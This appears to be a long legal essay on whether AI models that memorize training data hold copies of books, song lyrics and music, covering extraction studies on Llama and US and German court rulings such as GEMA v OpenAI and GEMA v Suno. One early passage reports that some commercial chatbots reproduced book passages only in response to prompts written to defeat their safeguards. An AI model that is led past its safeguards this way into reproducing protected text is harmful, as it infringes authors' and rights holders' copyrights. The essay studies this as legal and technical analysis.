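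The method also undercounts, because longer prompts can extract more of a book. With prompts of 50 tokens, about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, and with prompts of 800 tokens, nearly 80 percent was. This is good evidence about the weights, but it is a poor way to pirate the novel, since the user would have to type in a page or two to get the next three or four lines.

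Closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, are harder to test because outsiders see only the output that the service lets through. Lemley and Cooper cite a January 2026 study in which Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang extracted long, near-verbatim passages of books from four commercial systems that were then about a year old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced the passages only in response to prompts written to defeat their safeguards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced them without such prompts. There is little reason to think that closed models memorize less than open ones.

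### Whether a memorized book is a copy

In 2025 the US Copyright Office took the view that anything in a model's weights is fixed in the copyright sense, but it cited no case for this, as Lemley and Cooper point out. That view also doesn't settle whether a novel is in the weights at all.

Cooper and Grimmelmann regard a model that has memorized a work as a copy of it. They contrast the model with a video recorder, which copies any program equally well and has no connection with a program until someone records it. A model is much better at producing some works than others, and which ones depends on what its developer trained it on and how. On their account, the motives of a user who extracts the work don't affect whether the model is a copy. They don't say whether such a copy infringes, which depends on defenses such as fair use.

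With Llama 3.1, the same program and the same kind of prompt reproduced *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*, so only the weights can explain the difference.

Oren Bracha, a law professor, disagrees more about the law than about how the models work. In *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production* (2024), he treats copyright as a right over expression that reaches people, so a copy nobody reads or sees does not infringe. Lemley and Cooper like this as policy but doubt that it is the law in the United States. American courts have protected J. D. Salinger's unpublished letters, held that an early stage of a product can infringe before anything goes on sale, and awarded damages for copies of software that nobody used. Lemley and Cooper also cite another scholar's remark that the argument keeps returning despite repeated rejection.

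Matthew Sag objects that "there is no hard-edged distinction between memorization and learning". He argues that developers cannot eliminate memorization and should not want to, since a useful model ought to be able to quote well-known lines. If so, a rule that treats learning as lawful and memorization as infringement has no clear technical boundary to rely on.

He is right that there is a continuum. Cooper and colleagues deliberately did not count passages with probabilities between one in a thousand and one in ten quadrillion, because they could not be confident about them without many more controls. But copyright lawyers already work with a continuum, since no set number of borrowed words makes copying substantial. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B is so far toward one end that the unclear cases in the middle are no reason to hesitate about it.

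### Ease of extraction as the test

Cooper and Grimmelmann require only that the odds of a model producing the work be too high for coincidence. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to also require that someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. These two tests divide the works a model has trained on into three classes.

- Some works come out reliably from a short prompt, like *Harry Potter* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from Llama 3.1 70B. The model has stored something close enough to instructions for making the book that a court would probably find a copy.
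- Other works, like *Sandman Slim*, don't come out in any significant part even after thousands of attempts. The model contains no copy of them in any meaningful legal sense, as far as current methods can show.
- In between are works that appear only now and then, perhaps once in hundreds or thousands of runs. For these, Lemley and Cooper think, there is probably no legal copy until the work appears in an output.

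They reach the last conclusion tentatively, based partly on their comparison with a word processor. The middle class will be the difficult one, and it may be less stable than they would like.

Someone who samples at random needs about a thousand attempts to get a *Harry Potter* passage at the 0.1 percent cutoff, and has no way of knowing which answer is the real text. Yet that passage may be far more likely than any other continuation, in which case beam search can find it directly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), by much the same team, adapts beam search to find the likeliest continuations of a prompt and adds up the probability of all those that nearly match the original. This takes far less computation than repeated sampling. Many apparent failures turn out to be near-verbatim copies with a comma or two changed.

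So the same passage in the same weights can fall into the first class or the middle one, depending on the decoding procedure used to look for it. It is odd for the presence of a copy in a file to depend on a program outside the file. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will change as extraction research improves. A company could release a model that nobody can extract a book from, and learn a year later that it had been distributing the book all along. That is uncomfortable, but a publisher can also discover years later that one of its authors was a plagiarist.

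The bits in the table are a steadier measure, because they depend on little besides the weights and the prompt. If every passage of a novel were at the cutoff, random sampling would practically never produce the whole book, but anyone with the model and 2.5 kilobytes of extra data could rebuild its roughly 440 kilobytes exactly. A novel outside the training data would need well over 13 kilobytes of extra data, because the table uses the likeliest passage and most passages are much less predictable. Lemley and Cooper themselves ask how much a user has to put in to get a work out, and by that standard the middle class looks closer to *Harry Potter* than to *Sandman Slim*.

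They might answer that only someone who already has the novel can work out those 2.5 kilobytes, so in practice nobody will get the book this way. That is true, and it is a good reason for a court to award small damages, but it is a weaker reason for saying that the book is not in the model.

### What American courts have said about models

The American decisions so far concern the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training set.

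In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' suit over Stable Diffusion, the judge dismissed that claim in 2023. The artists rewrote their complaint to say that the model contains compressed copies of their works, and in August 2024 he let the case proceed. At that stage, he did not consider it an obstacle that the works were present only as mathematical representations. No American judge has come closer to ruling on whether a model's weights contain a copy, but he decided only that the artists may try to prove it.

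In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case over the Llama models, the judge rejected the derivative-work claim in 2023 and ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025. Meta's expert could not get more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of the models. That is unsurprising for *Sandman Slim*, but Coates was also a plaintiff, and Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, measured in 50-token passages. J. K. Rowling, whose book would have been the best evidence, was not a party to the case.

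In May 2026, a New York judge dismissed a similar theory about outputs in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a suit against the company behind the music generator Udio. The plaintiffs had argued that the generator's songs were derivative works because the model had trained on their recordings.

Cooper and colleagues think their results could be used to show, for a few books, the substantial similarity that a derivative-work claim requires. The same results make class actions difficult, because a few named plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone only if their claims have enough in common. You can predict almost nothing about how much of one book Llama memorized from how much it memorized of another, even when both have the same author.

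### If the weights are a copy

If the weights count as a copy of the book, every download would make another, so the consequences are largest for companies that publish their models. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from the website Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025, well after downloads had peaked. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate a million downloads in total, which would mean a million unlicensed copies of *Harry Potter*. They describe the possible damages across all memorized books as an existential threat to developers.

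That may be too strong for the largest companies. Instead of proving actual losses, a copyright owner can ask for statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. The maximum is the same for a million downloads of *Harry Potter* as for one. If a model had memorized 2,000 registered books, the maximum would be $300 million, which Meta could pay but a university laboratory could not. Actual damages have no such limit, but Rowling's publisher would have to show that people used Llama instead of buying the book.

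Courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, as they have with bootleg DVDs. Destroying a model to remove a few books would be drastic, and Lemley and Cooper think a judge would have good equitable reasons to refuse. An order to remove only the books may be impossible to carry out, because nobody knows how to take one work entirely out of the weights without damaging the model's other abilities. Because the model is open, an order against Meta would also leave the copies that other people have downloaded.

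Developers could also license the memorized works, but Lemley and Cooper say that finding them all is computationally infeasible. Cooper and colleagues needed 394 days of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) to test 200 books on 14 models. At that rate, testing all of Books3 would take about 394,000 days of GPU time, more than a university could manage. A company with 10,000 such chips could do it in about 40 days, and sooner for a single model. The rest of the training data is much larger than Books3, so the objection holds for the whole set, but a developer could check the books.

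### Copies too trivial to count

Under American law, copying that is *de minimis*, or trivial, is not infringement. Copying is usually trivial because the defendant took very little, so the rule could cover a model's memorization of one short paragraph. Courts also apply the rule when the copy is hard to notice, even if it is complete. In *Sandoval v. New Line Cinema* (1998), a photographer lost a suit over pictures that appeared briefly and out of focus in the background of a film.

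Lemley and Cooper suggest extending the *de minimis* defense to works that are in the weights but that users cannot practically extract. They admit that this would be an extension, and cite a study by Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz that found the defense usually fails. The extension would also help the wrong companies. A service that filters its outputs could argue that nobody will see the book, while Meta, which releases its weights without a filter, could not. Lemley and Cooper already consider the harsher treatment of open models bad policy, and this defense would widen the gap between how open and closed models are treated.

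They would prefer a law that covered only copies that reach people, so that copyright holders could sue over a model's outputs but not its weights. A court might reach that result by extending the buffer ruling in *Cartoon Network*, but weights, unlike those buffers, last as long as anyone keeps the file.

### Fair use after *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

A developer's best remaining defense is fair use. When a memorized book never appears in an output and only affects how the model writes other things, Lemley and Cooper think the copy in the weights is probably as fair as the copy in the training set. District judges found training fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey*. Lemley and Cooper see one important difference, that developers sell access to their models but not their training sets. The Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits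 of Prince.

Cooper and colleagues also point out a difference between open models and Google Books. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that Google could scan whole books and show short snippets, and it dismissed the worry that hackers might steal the scans. Anyone who downloads an open model already has the file and doesn't need to break into a server. Cooper and colleagues doubt that many people will use Llama to read *Harry Potter* when there are easier ways to pirate it, but they think this difference complicates the fair use defense.

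On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. Three University of Toronto students founded a rival, ROSS Intelligence, whose search engine answered plain-language questions with passages from court opinions.

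To train it, ROSS hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled from great to irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The trial judge found that the questions followed 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying, and ROSS no longer contested this on appeal. ROSS had closed its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

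Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. ROSS's use was not fair, she held, because it had used them for a highly similar purpose and set out to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

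Writers on both sides saw consequences for generative AI. Madigan (2026) gives the copyright owners' view in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use and says that the court got merger wrong. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be stated in only a few ways, as may be true of a point of law. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect the pending suits to test its reasoning almost at once.

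The ruling does not address whether weights are a copy, but it is relevant to the defense that users never see the copy. The court ruled against ROSS even though its users never saw a headnote. Its search engine could return only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. A developer therefore cannot count on winning merely because the protected text stays inside the system.

Meta could still argue that its case is different. Jahner (2026) pointed out before the ruling, in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, that ROSS competed with Westlaw more directly than general-purpose models compete with the works they train on. People don't usually choose between Llama and a Harry Potter novel. But headnotes are factual and brief, and courts generally give fiction stronger protection, which would count against Meta. The decision binds federal trial judges only in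 the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands. *Kadrey*, *Bartz* and *Andersen* are California cases, and the *New York Times* is suing in New York.

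## GEMA v OpenAI: song lyrics in ChatGPT

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) found copies of the lyrics of nine songs in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT. It held OpenAI liable for those copies and for the lyrics in ChatGPT's responses to users. American courts have not yet decided whether a model can contain a copy of a particular work. OpenAI has appealed against the German judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), whose title means roughly "unlawful reproduction through memorization of works in and by an AI language model".

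### Nine songs and a few plain questions

GEMA, the collecting society that licenses music in Germany for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine songs. They included Herbert Grönemeyer's *Männer*, Reinhard Mey's *Über den Wolken* and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on all nine lyrics. It ran the models on servers at several sites in Europe, one of them in Germany, so GEMA did not need an argument about imports like the one Getty had lost a week earlier.

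GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title. They also asked who wrote the lyrics and what the chorus was, and then asked for the first and second verses. Some tests used ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4. Others used custom versions based on GPT-4o, which the lawyers had set up as experts on song lyrics with web search switched off, so the words had to come from the model.

According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the chatbot reproduced the lyrics largely verbatim. That was true of five songs, but for the other four the chatbot got a passage right and made up much of the rest. It gave the 25-word chorus of *36 Grad* exactly and then invented a first verse. From *Männer* it reproduced only the first four lines (15 words).

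### How the judges found lyrics in a model they did not open

OpenAI said its models store no specific training data. It said the weights reflect relationships between words that the model learned from the whole training set, and that "memorization" is only researchers' term for a model's ability to sometimes output text identical to something in that set. On this account, a matching output would not prove anything about what the weights contain. OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the results by trying its prompts repeatedly and by telling the custom chatbots that they were experts. It added that most of the outputs were hallucinations.

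The judges compared the outputs with the lyrics and did not examine the weights. They inferred memorization because the lyrics had been in the training data, very simple questions produced them in recognizable form, and texts that long and complex do not reappear by chance. They relied on published research, including the essay by Cooper and Grimmelmann.

To show how easily a user can provoke an output, OpenAI's lawyers wrote a riddle with 13 clues. The clues included another word for "without breath", the product of six and six, and the surname of the goalkeeper Manuel who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany. Together, the answers combined lines from the choruses of *Atemlos* and *36 Grad*. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, whose few simple questions were nothing like it. They were right. The riddle yields one word per clue, so the user supplies the lyrics word by word, whereas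 GEMA's lawyers supplied a title.

The case against coincidence is weakest for *Männer*, where only 15 words matched and each of the four lines begins with the title. That leaves 11 words to explain. If a model that had never seen the song had an average 30 percent chance of getting each word right, it would produce all 11 about once in half a million attempts. GEMA's lawyers may have tried more than once, but not hundreds of thousands of times.

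The judges went beyond this evidence when they wrote that the model had taken in the lyrics completely. GEMA blamed the invented verses on the random selection of tokens, which can lead a chatbot away from a text that the weights hold in full. That is possible, but nobody seems to have tested it here. According to the judgment, OpenAI's programming interface lets users see the probabilities the model gives to tokens, which might have shown whether the correct word was still a strong candidate where the chatbot departed from the lyrics. The lack of a test doesn't change who wins, since copying part of a work is enough, but it leaves unclear how much of each song OpenAI copied.

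### A copy made of probabilities

Section 16 of Germany's copyright act implements the EU's reproduction right. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, defines a reproduction as any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The Munich judges applied that definition in two steps.

The judges first considered whether the lyrics were fixed in the model. Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". To show how broad this is, the judges cited earlier rulings that had found reproductions in MP3 files, in a search engine's thumbnails, and in fragments of a broadcast that pass through a satellite decoder's memory. They reasoned that copyright does not depend on the technology, so it doesn't matter that the lyrics are present only as probability values. In their view,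 it is enough that training has enabled the model to generate statistically likely sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce the lyrics.

OpenAI objected that every earlier technology had left an identifiable set of data representing the work, even if in fragments, whereas nobody can point to the weights that represent *Männer*. It added that the probability of a particular sequence of words does not exist until the model processes a prompt.

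The judges answered the point about fragments with a comparison from the scholars Pesch and Böhme, who had likened a model to a progressive JPEG. Such a file stores a coarse version of the whole picture first and adds finer detail in later passes, so the data for any one patch are scattered through the file. The comparison only partly works, because a programmer can find every byte that belongs to the patch, and all the bytes belong to the same picture, whereas GPT-4 uses the same weights for nine songs and for everything else it does. But sharing weights does not rule out a copy, just as it would not for the few photographs, out of a thousand, that a small network reproduces well.

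OpenAI's point about the prompt proves too much. The colors of a JPEG's pixels don't exist until software calculates them either.

In the second step, the judges found that people could perceive the lyrics indirectly, because anyone with a phone or computer could display them by asking a simple question. OpenAI argued for a stricter test, under which a copy must be able to reproduce the work repeatedly, because section 16 mentions devices for "repeatable" playback of pictures and sounds. The judges replied that the legislature had added those words in 1965 only to make clear that records, tapes and films count as copies. GEMA had met the stricter test anyway by submitting further outputs for all nine songs.

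### Does "in any form" reach weights?

German scholars were divided before the ruling. Leistner and Antoine had drawn on decisions of the EU's Court of Justice in discussing whether a copy has to be a distinct, identifiable thing. In the main decision, *Levola Hengelo* (2018), the court refused copyright in the taste of a cheese because taste is subjective. The Munich judges replied that *Levola Hengelo* was about whether something is a work at all, and nobody doubts that a song lyric is. That seems correct. If an original is vague, the public can't tell what it may not copy, but the lyrics are definite, and anyone can check an output against them.

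On the other side, Sesing-Wagenpfeil had argued that training marks out a path through the model so strongly that the path describes the protected sequence of words. Lemley and Cooper use a similar picture, a tree in which one branch leads to the book, but unlike them, Sesing-Wagenpfeil counts a strongly marked branch as a fixed copy.

The words "by any means and in any form" can cover model weights, but they don't specify how much of the work the weights must contain. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so if everything it could generate counted, it would be a copy of almost every song ever written. The judges avoided this by requiring that the work was in the training data and that the sequence is statistically likely. They set no threshold for "likely" because they did not need one for these songs.

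The judges also went further than the case required, since ChatGPT gave the lyrics in answer to a one-line question. They said a model reproduces a work even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's weights. Raue takes the opposite view in a standard commentary on the German copyright act. Haviv and colleagues argue similarly that an encrypted PDF is not a copy if nobody has the key. If other courts adopt the Munich remark, it would cover works that only a research team can extract, which Lemley and Cooper would probably leave out.

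The English judge in the Getty case had reached the opposite result on model weights, but Getty had conceded that its photographs were not in the model.

### Why the mining exception did not help

Section 44b of Germany's copyright act implements the EU exception for text and data mining, the automatic analysis of works. OpenAI argued that the exception must cover any copies that training leaves in a model. A 2018 European Commission paper shows that EU lawmakers knew about AI training when they adopted the exception, and one of the exception's stated aims is to encourage new technology.

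The judges agreed with the premise. They divided the life of a model into three phases, following earlier German scholarship and a 2024 Hamburg ruling about LAION, the group that compiled the list of pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. Developers first collect works and convert them into machine-readable form, then train the model, and finally people use it. The exception covers the copies made in the first phase, including copies for AI training.

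The court based this limit on the exception's purpose. Anyone may extract facts and patterns from a work, but analyzing it by computer usually requires copying it first, and the exception permits those preparatory copies because they don't compete with the work. A lyric that stays in the weights isn't a step toward further analysis, and it lets the model give people the lyric itself.

OpenAI weakened its own position by telling the court that its models are not designed to reproduce training data. On that account, nobody had made the copies for the purpose of mining. The judges used a similar concession against OpenAI's claim that lyricists had consented by letting their words appear on open websites. An owner who does that may have to accept ordinary uses of the page, but OpenAI had called regurgitation a "rare bug", so it could hardly say that owners should have expected it.

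The judges refused to extend the mining exception by analogy. The law gives authors no payment for mining, on the assumption that mining does them little harm, and extending the exception would leave them unpaid for copies that do harm them. The judges also thought that the companies that create the risk of memorization should bear it.

The judges' reading of the exception's purpose is persuasive, but they also wrote that if the state of the art cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. They had recorded that researchers have no complete solution, and OpenAI said it could not rule out regurgitation entirely. Taken literally, the sentence would make the exception nearly useless for large language models, just after the judges had said that it applies to them. It makes more sense to treat each memorized work as a separate infringement and let the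 exception cover the preparatory copying of the other works. The headline of Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) states that the exception "does not help in LLM training", which is broader than the main holding. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* applies the exclusion only to memorization and to the lyrics in the outputs.

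Since the exception did not apply, the judges did not have to decide whether GEMA had validly reserved its rights. OpenAI had objected that the reservation was in the legal notice on GEMA's website and was not machine-readable. The ruling on memorization should therefore help authors who never reserved their rights.

OpenAI also invoked the exception for research organizations, arguing that its parent had started as a nonprofit and that it does scientific research. A commercial organization qualifies only if it reinvests all its profits in research or has a state-recognized public-interest mandate, and OpenAI had not claimed to meet either condition. It also argued that the nine lyrics were a trivial accessory to the training set. The German rule on accessories requires a main work, and the judges did not see how a training set could be a work.

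### Why OpenAI answered for the outputs

Lyrics generated by a chatbot can infringe even if half of them are invented, provided the other half is recognizable. The judges looked for surviving original elements rather than comparing overall impressions, and found protected expression even in the four lines of *Männer*. They pointed to the repeated opening word, the rhythm, and the contrast between outward strength and secret weeping. The chorus of *36 Grad* qualified for protection partly because it reverses the saying that life is hard.

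OpenAI described its outputs as independent creations. GEMA replied that nothing magical had happened, which recalls Learned Hand's example of a person who, by some magic, composes Keats's ode without ever having known it. The judges agreed with GEMA. They found that the lyrics had been in the training data and were in the model, so the chatbot was reproducing memorized text.

The judges found that the outputs infringed copyright in two ways. First, copies of the lyrics were made in the memory of users' devices and in the chat histories on OpenAI's servers. Second, OpenAI made the lyrics available to the public, since anyone with an internet connection could call them up. OpenAI objected that making a text available requires the text held ready to match the text that comes out, and that random variation prevents this. The judges replied that the possibility of access is enough.

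OpenAI's main defense was that the user makes the copy, because the prompt determines the content and starts the process. Under German case law, the maker of a copy is whoever carries out the technical act of fixing the work, and judges identify the wrongdoer with a test from criminal law, which asks who had control over the act. The Munich judges found that OpenAI had control, because it had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and the words had come from the models. They held that merely triggering the process with a prompt did not make the user the copier.

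A user who provokes an output can gain control over it, and OpenAI's riddle is presumably an example. So the court treated the simplicity of GEMA's questions both as evidence of what the model contained and as the reason for holding OpenAI responsible.

The judges distinguished a 2024 German ruling on internet radio recorders, in which the user counted as the maker of the recording. That ruling is the closest German counterpart to the Cablevision decision, and OpenAI's argument from it has some merit. Somebody who asks for the lyrics of *Männer* names the work they want, as a Cablevision customer did. But the recorder captures a song that a radio station is broadcasting, while ChatGPT generates the words from its own weights. A New York judge bound by the Cablevision decision would first consider the role of the user who requested the lyrics, and might well reach a different answer on the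 same facts.

It matters who made the copies, because German law allows private individuals to make some copies for their own use. If the users had made them, many might have been lawful, leaving the lyricists with nobody to sue. OpenAI is a company and cannot rely on the private copying rule. It also could not defend the outputs as quotations or pastiche. The judges held that a model cannot pursue the purpose of a quotation, which is to engage with what somebody else wrote, and that the users' plain questions had no artistic content.

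### Invented verses under the lyricists' names

GEMA lost one claim. It had asked the court to stop ChatGPT from naming the lyricists as authors of the altered lyrics, relying on the general right of personality, which in Germany protects a person's dignity and reputation.

For *36 Grad* and *Junge*, the claim failed on the facts, because the chatbot had credited the bands that perform the songs, 2raumwohnung and Die Ärzte, and not the lyricists. For the other seven songs, GEMA's success in proving the copying undermined the claim in law. The right of personality protects artists against having somebody else's work passed off as theirs, as in a 1989 case about the painter Emil Nolde, but the judges had just held that the chatbot's versions were adaptations of the lyricists' own songs. The judges added that the false lyrics affected the writers only in their professional lives, where the right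 is weaker, and not severely enough to violate it.

German copyright law has a separate rule against distorting an author's work, which fits the complaint better. The judges did not decide whether that rule applied, because they had already banned the outputs altogether. GEMA had to pay a fifth of the costs.

That leaves a gap in protection for authors whose work a chatbot has barely memorised. If it generates an entirely new song and attributes it to Grönemeyer, there is no copying, but the Nolde principle should apply.

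### The order against OpenAI

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and to stop reproducing them or making them available in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also has to disclose what it earned from the infringements and pay damages, which have yet to be determined. An output filter might satisfy the second part of the ban, but it cannot satisfy the first, which concerns the models themselves.

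OpenAI told the court that nobody can yet make a model unlearn a particular text and that it might have to withdraw its service from Germany. It asked for at least six months to adapt. The judges refused, reasoning that OpenAI had already had enough time, since GEMA had sent a formal warning in November 2024 and OpenAI said that training a new model takes six months. It could also buy a license. The judges rejected the argument that GEMA was abusing its rights to force a licensing model on the company, because a collecting society may also want to stop unlicensed use. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, GEMA wants fees for training as well as for outputs and what users do with them.

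The judges also found OpenAI at least negligent. It had known about memorization since 2021 at the latest, when it helped Nicholas Carlini's team confirm that more than 600 passages extracted from GPT-2 came from the training data. An OpenAI employee co-wrote that study.

### Should the EU's Court of Justice have decided?

National courts can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. GEMA, not OpenAI, asked the Munich judges to make such a request, because it worried that the Hungarian court in *Like Company v Google* had described the technology too imprecisely in its own request to get a useful answer. The judges declined because they had no doubts about the reproduction right or the exception, and they were confident that the Court of Justice would address the central issue in the Hungarian case anyway.

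A trial court is free to decide this way. But elsewhere in the judgment, the judges accepted that the highest courts had not yet settled how far either rule reaches, and that no view clearly prevailed among scholars. They wrote this to explain why OpenAI could not plead a mistake of law. The two passages are consistent, because a judge can be sure of an answer that others dispute, but the second is a good argument for a referral.

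Their confidence in the Hungarian case now looks misplaced. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, partly because the publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, and training is not such a use. His provisional remarks do discuss the trained model separately from the training process, but if the judges follow his advice, they will probably not address the model.

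The Munich case would have been a much better one to refer to the Court of Justice than the Hungarian case. The training data were undisputed, GEMA was relying on ordinary copyright, and ChatGPT produced the lyrics on request. But a referral would have delayed the judgment. The Hungarian questions reached the Court in April 2025, and the Advocate General's opinion took 19 months.

The appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court and was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to the music site laut.de in *KI-Urteil* (2026). The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* also lists it as pending. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce the ban if it posts security of €200,000 for each of the ban's two parts. OpenAI had wanted the amount to reflect about 18 months of lost profits, but the judges found its figures too vague. The appeal judges can refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European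 Union. If the case reaches Germany's Federal Court of Justice, that court will normally have to refer any point of EU law that is still unclear.

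## GEMA v Suno: songs in an audio model

GEMA's Munich cases against OpenAI and Suno both involved Kristina Bach's hit *Atemlos durch die Nacht*, the first over its lyrics and the second over its tune. Suno is an American company whose service turns a prompt into a finished song with vocals and instruments. On July 31, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained copies of Bach's composition and five others: *Rasputin* and *Daddy Cool*, which Boney M. made famous, Alphaville's *Big in Japan* and *Forever Young*, and the refrain of Lou Bega's *Mambo No. 5*. In the Suno case, GEMA claimed no rights in the lyrics or any recording.

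The same chamber had decided the OpenAI case, and it kept its earlier views on when a memorized work is a copy and why the text and data mining exception does not cover such a copy. The facts were harder with music than with lyrics, which a chatbot can repeat word for word. Suno's software discards part of every recording before training starts, and none of the songs GEMA played to the judges matched its original exactly.

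### Sound cut into tokens

Suno trained its model on millions of complete recordings and did not dispute that the six songs were among them. It took the recordings from YouTube by stream-ripping (saving a stream as a permanent file), bypassing a technical barrier against downloads. It then linked them to information such as title, genre and lyrics, so a user who types in a song's lyrics is entering a label that was used in training.

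To turn sound into something a model can predict, software cuts a recording into slices of about 10 to 50 milliseconds, or roughly 5,000 to 24,000 slices for a four-minute song. It represents each slice with a token, a number that stands for properties such as loudness, timbre, brightness and whether anyone is singing. This step, called quantization, drops fine detail by design, so nobody can rebuild the recording exactly from the tokens.

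Suno's system combines a transformer and a diffusion model. The transformer predicts the next token from the earlier ones, as a text model does. The diffusion model removes noise from sound, much as Stable Diffusion removes it from a picture.

### Suno's case that no song was left

Suno said its weights held only general patterns and rules of music. It calculated that they could not hold even 1 percent of the training data, and asked why a model that had kept only a few songs would have kept these six. The judges replied that GEMA had never claimed the model held all the training data. Suno's calculation would not have helped it much anyway, since a tenth of a percent of two million recordings is still 2,000 songs.

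Suno also argued that the detail lost in quantization could not be recovered. The judges answered that quantization removes what people can hardly hear, as MP3 compression does, and that the EU's Court of Justice had already treated MP3 files as copies. They also said GEMA did not have to identify the weights that hold *Rasputin*. To explain why, they repeated the OpenAI ruling's comparison with a progressive JPEG, in which the data for any one part of the picture are scattered through the file.

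Suno's lawyers then argued that a copy must be a stable, separate object in the model from which someone could play the song repeatedly, and that nobody has a "parameter player" for weights. The judges thought the music generator was a sufficient player. They added that on Suno's reading even saving a work as a JPEG would not be copying. The JPEG comparison fails because a JPEG meets Suno's requirement. It is a separate file that any viewer program opens as the same picture every time.

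### Where the MP3 comparison fits

Suno's software turns *Forever Young* into a string of tokens, which is a compressed recording very like an MP3. A decoder can turn the string back into something close to the original sound. But Suno made those strings for training, and the judges were deciding about the model's weights. The computer uses the weights, which do not hold the string as a file, to calculate how probable each next token is, given the prompt and the tokens so far.

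The comparison therefore refutes the argument about lost detail, but it can't show that a particular song is in the weights, so the judges needed the outputs to establish that.

GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", with nothing about the melody. They ran the same prompt 176 times for *Atemlos*, 124 times for *Big in Japan* and between 4 and 14 times for the other songs. Suno returns two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had 352 versions of *Atemlos* to choose from. It filed one recording per song, the one that showed the copying most plainly. GEMA said that other outputs infringed too but did not give them to the court, so the judgment doesn't show how often the tunes came out.

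An MP3 plays the same song every time, whereas Suno's output can vary. The judges attributed this variation to the random selection of each token, which they placed outside the model. But the network is just as fixed for songs it was not trained on, so the fact that it is fixed is not evidence that it contains *Atemlos*.

The resemblance between the outputs and the originals is much better evidence. Suno attributed it to the lyrics, arguing that their syllables and stresses dictate the rhythm and the shape of the melody. The judges accepted that words affect which notes are long or stressed. But words do not determine the pitches, the chords or the tempo, and the same lyrics can be set as a slow ballad or a dance track.

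Suppose Suno is right that the lyrics fix the rhythm, and that a competent imitator of 1980s pop would choose the right next note one time in three. The imitator would get thirty notes in a row right about once in 200 trillion attempts. The judges found that the output's melody in the verse of *Forever Young* differed from the original by a single auxiliary note. GEMA had 24 recordings of that song to choose from, but that makes no practical difference to the odds.

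The judges also relied on *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues named after a garbled line of an Eminem song. *Bob's Confetti* found that Suno's model was especially prone to produce music close to the original when given nonsense that kept the sounds, rhymes and rhythm of real lyrics. Lyrics apparently prompt the model to reproduce the tune. Lemley and Cooper's measure is how much of a work the user has to supply. It counts against Suno here, because GEMA was suing only over the music, and its staff had supplied all of the words but none of the music.

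The unknown success rate matters more under the other part of Lemley and Cooper's view, that a court should find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. *Mambo No. 5* took four prompts to extract. If *Atemlos* appeared only once in 352 recordings, it would be a doubtful case. The Munich judges avoided the problem by repeating their view from the OpenAI case that a copy need not be repeatable or easy to perceive.

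Suno asked for an expert to examine whether the songs were stored in the model. The judges refused, partly because they regarded the classification of weights as a question of law and partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. Their conclusion is probably right, but the refusal left them without the best available evidence. An expert with the weights could have run the original recordings through the model and measured the probability it assigned to each token, which would have shown how much of each song the model had retained.

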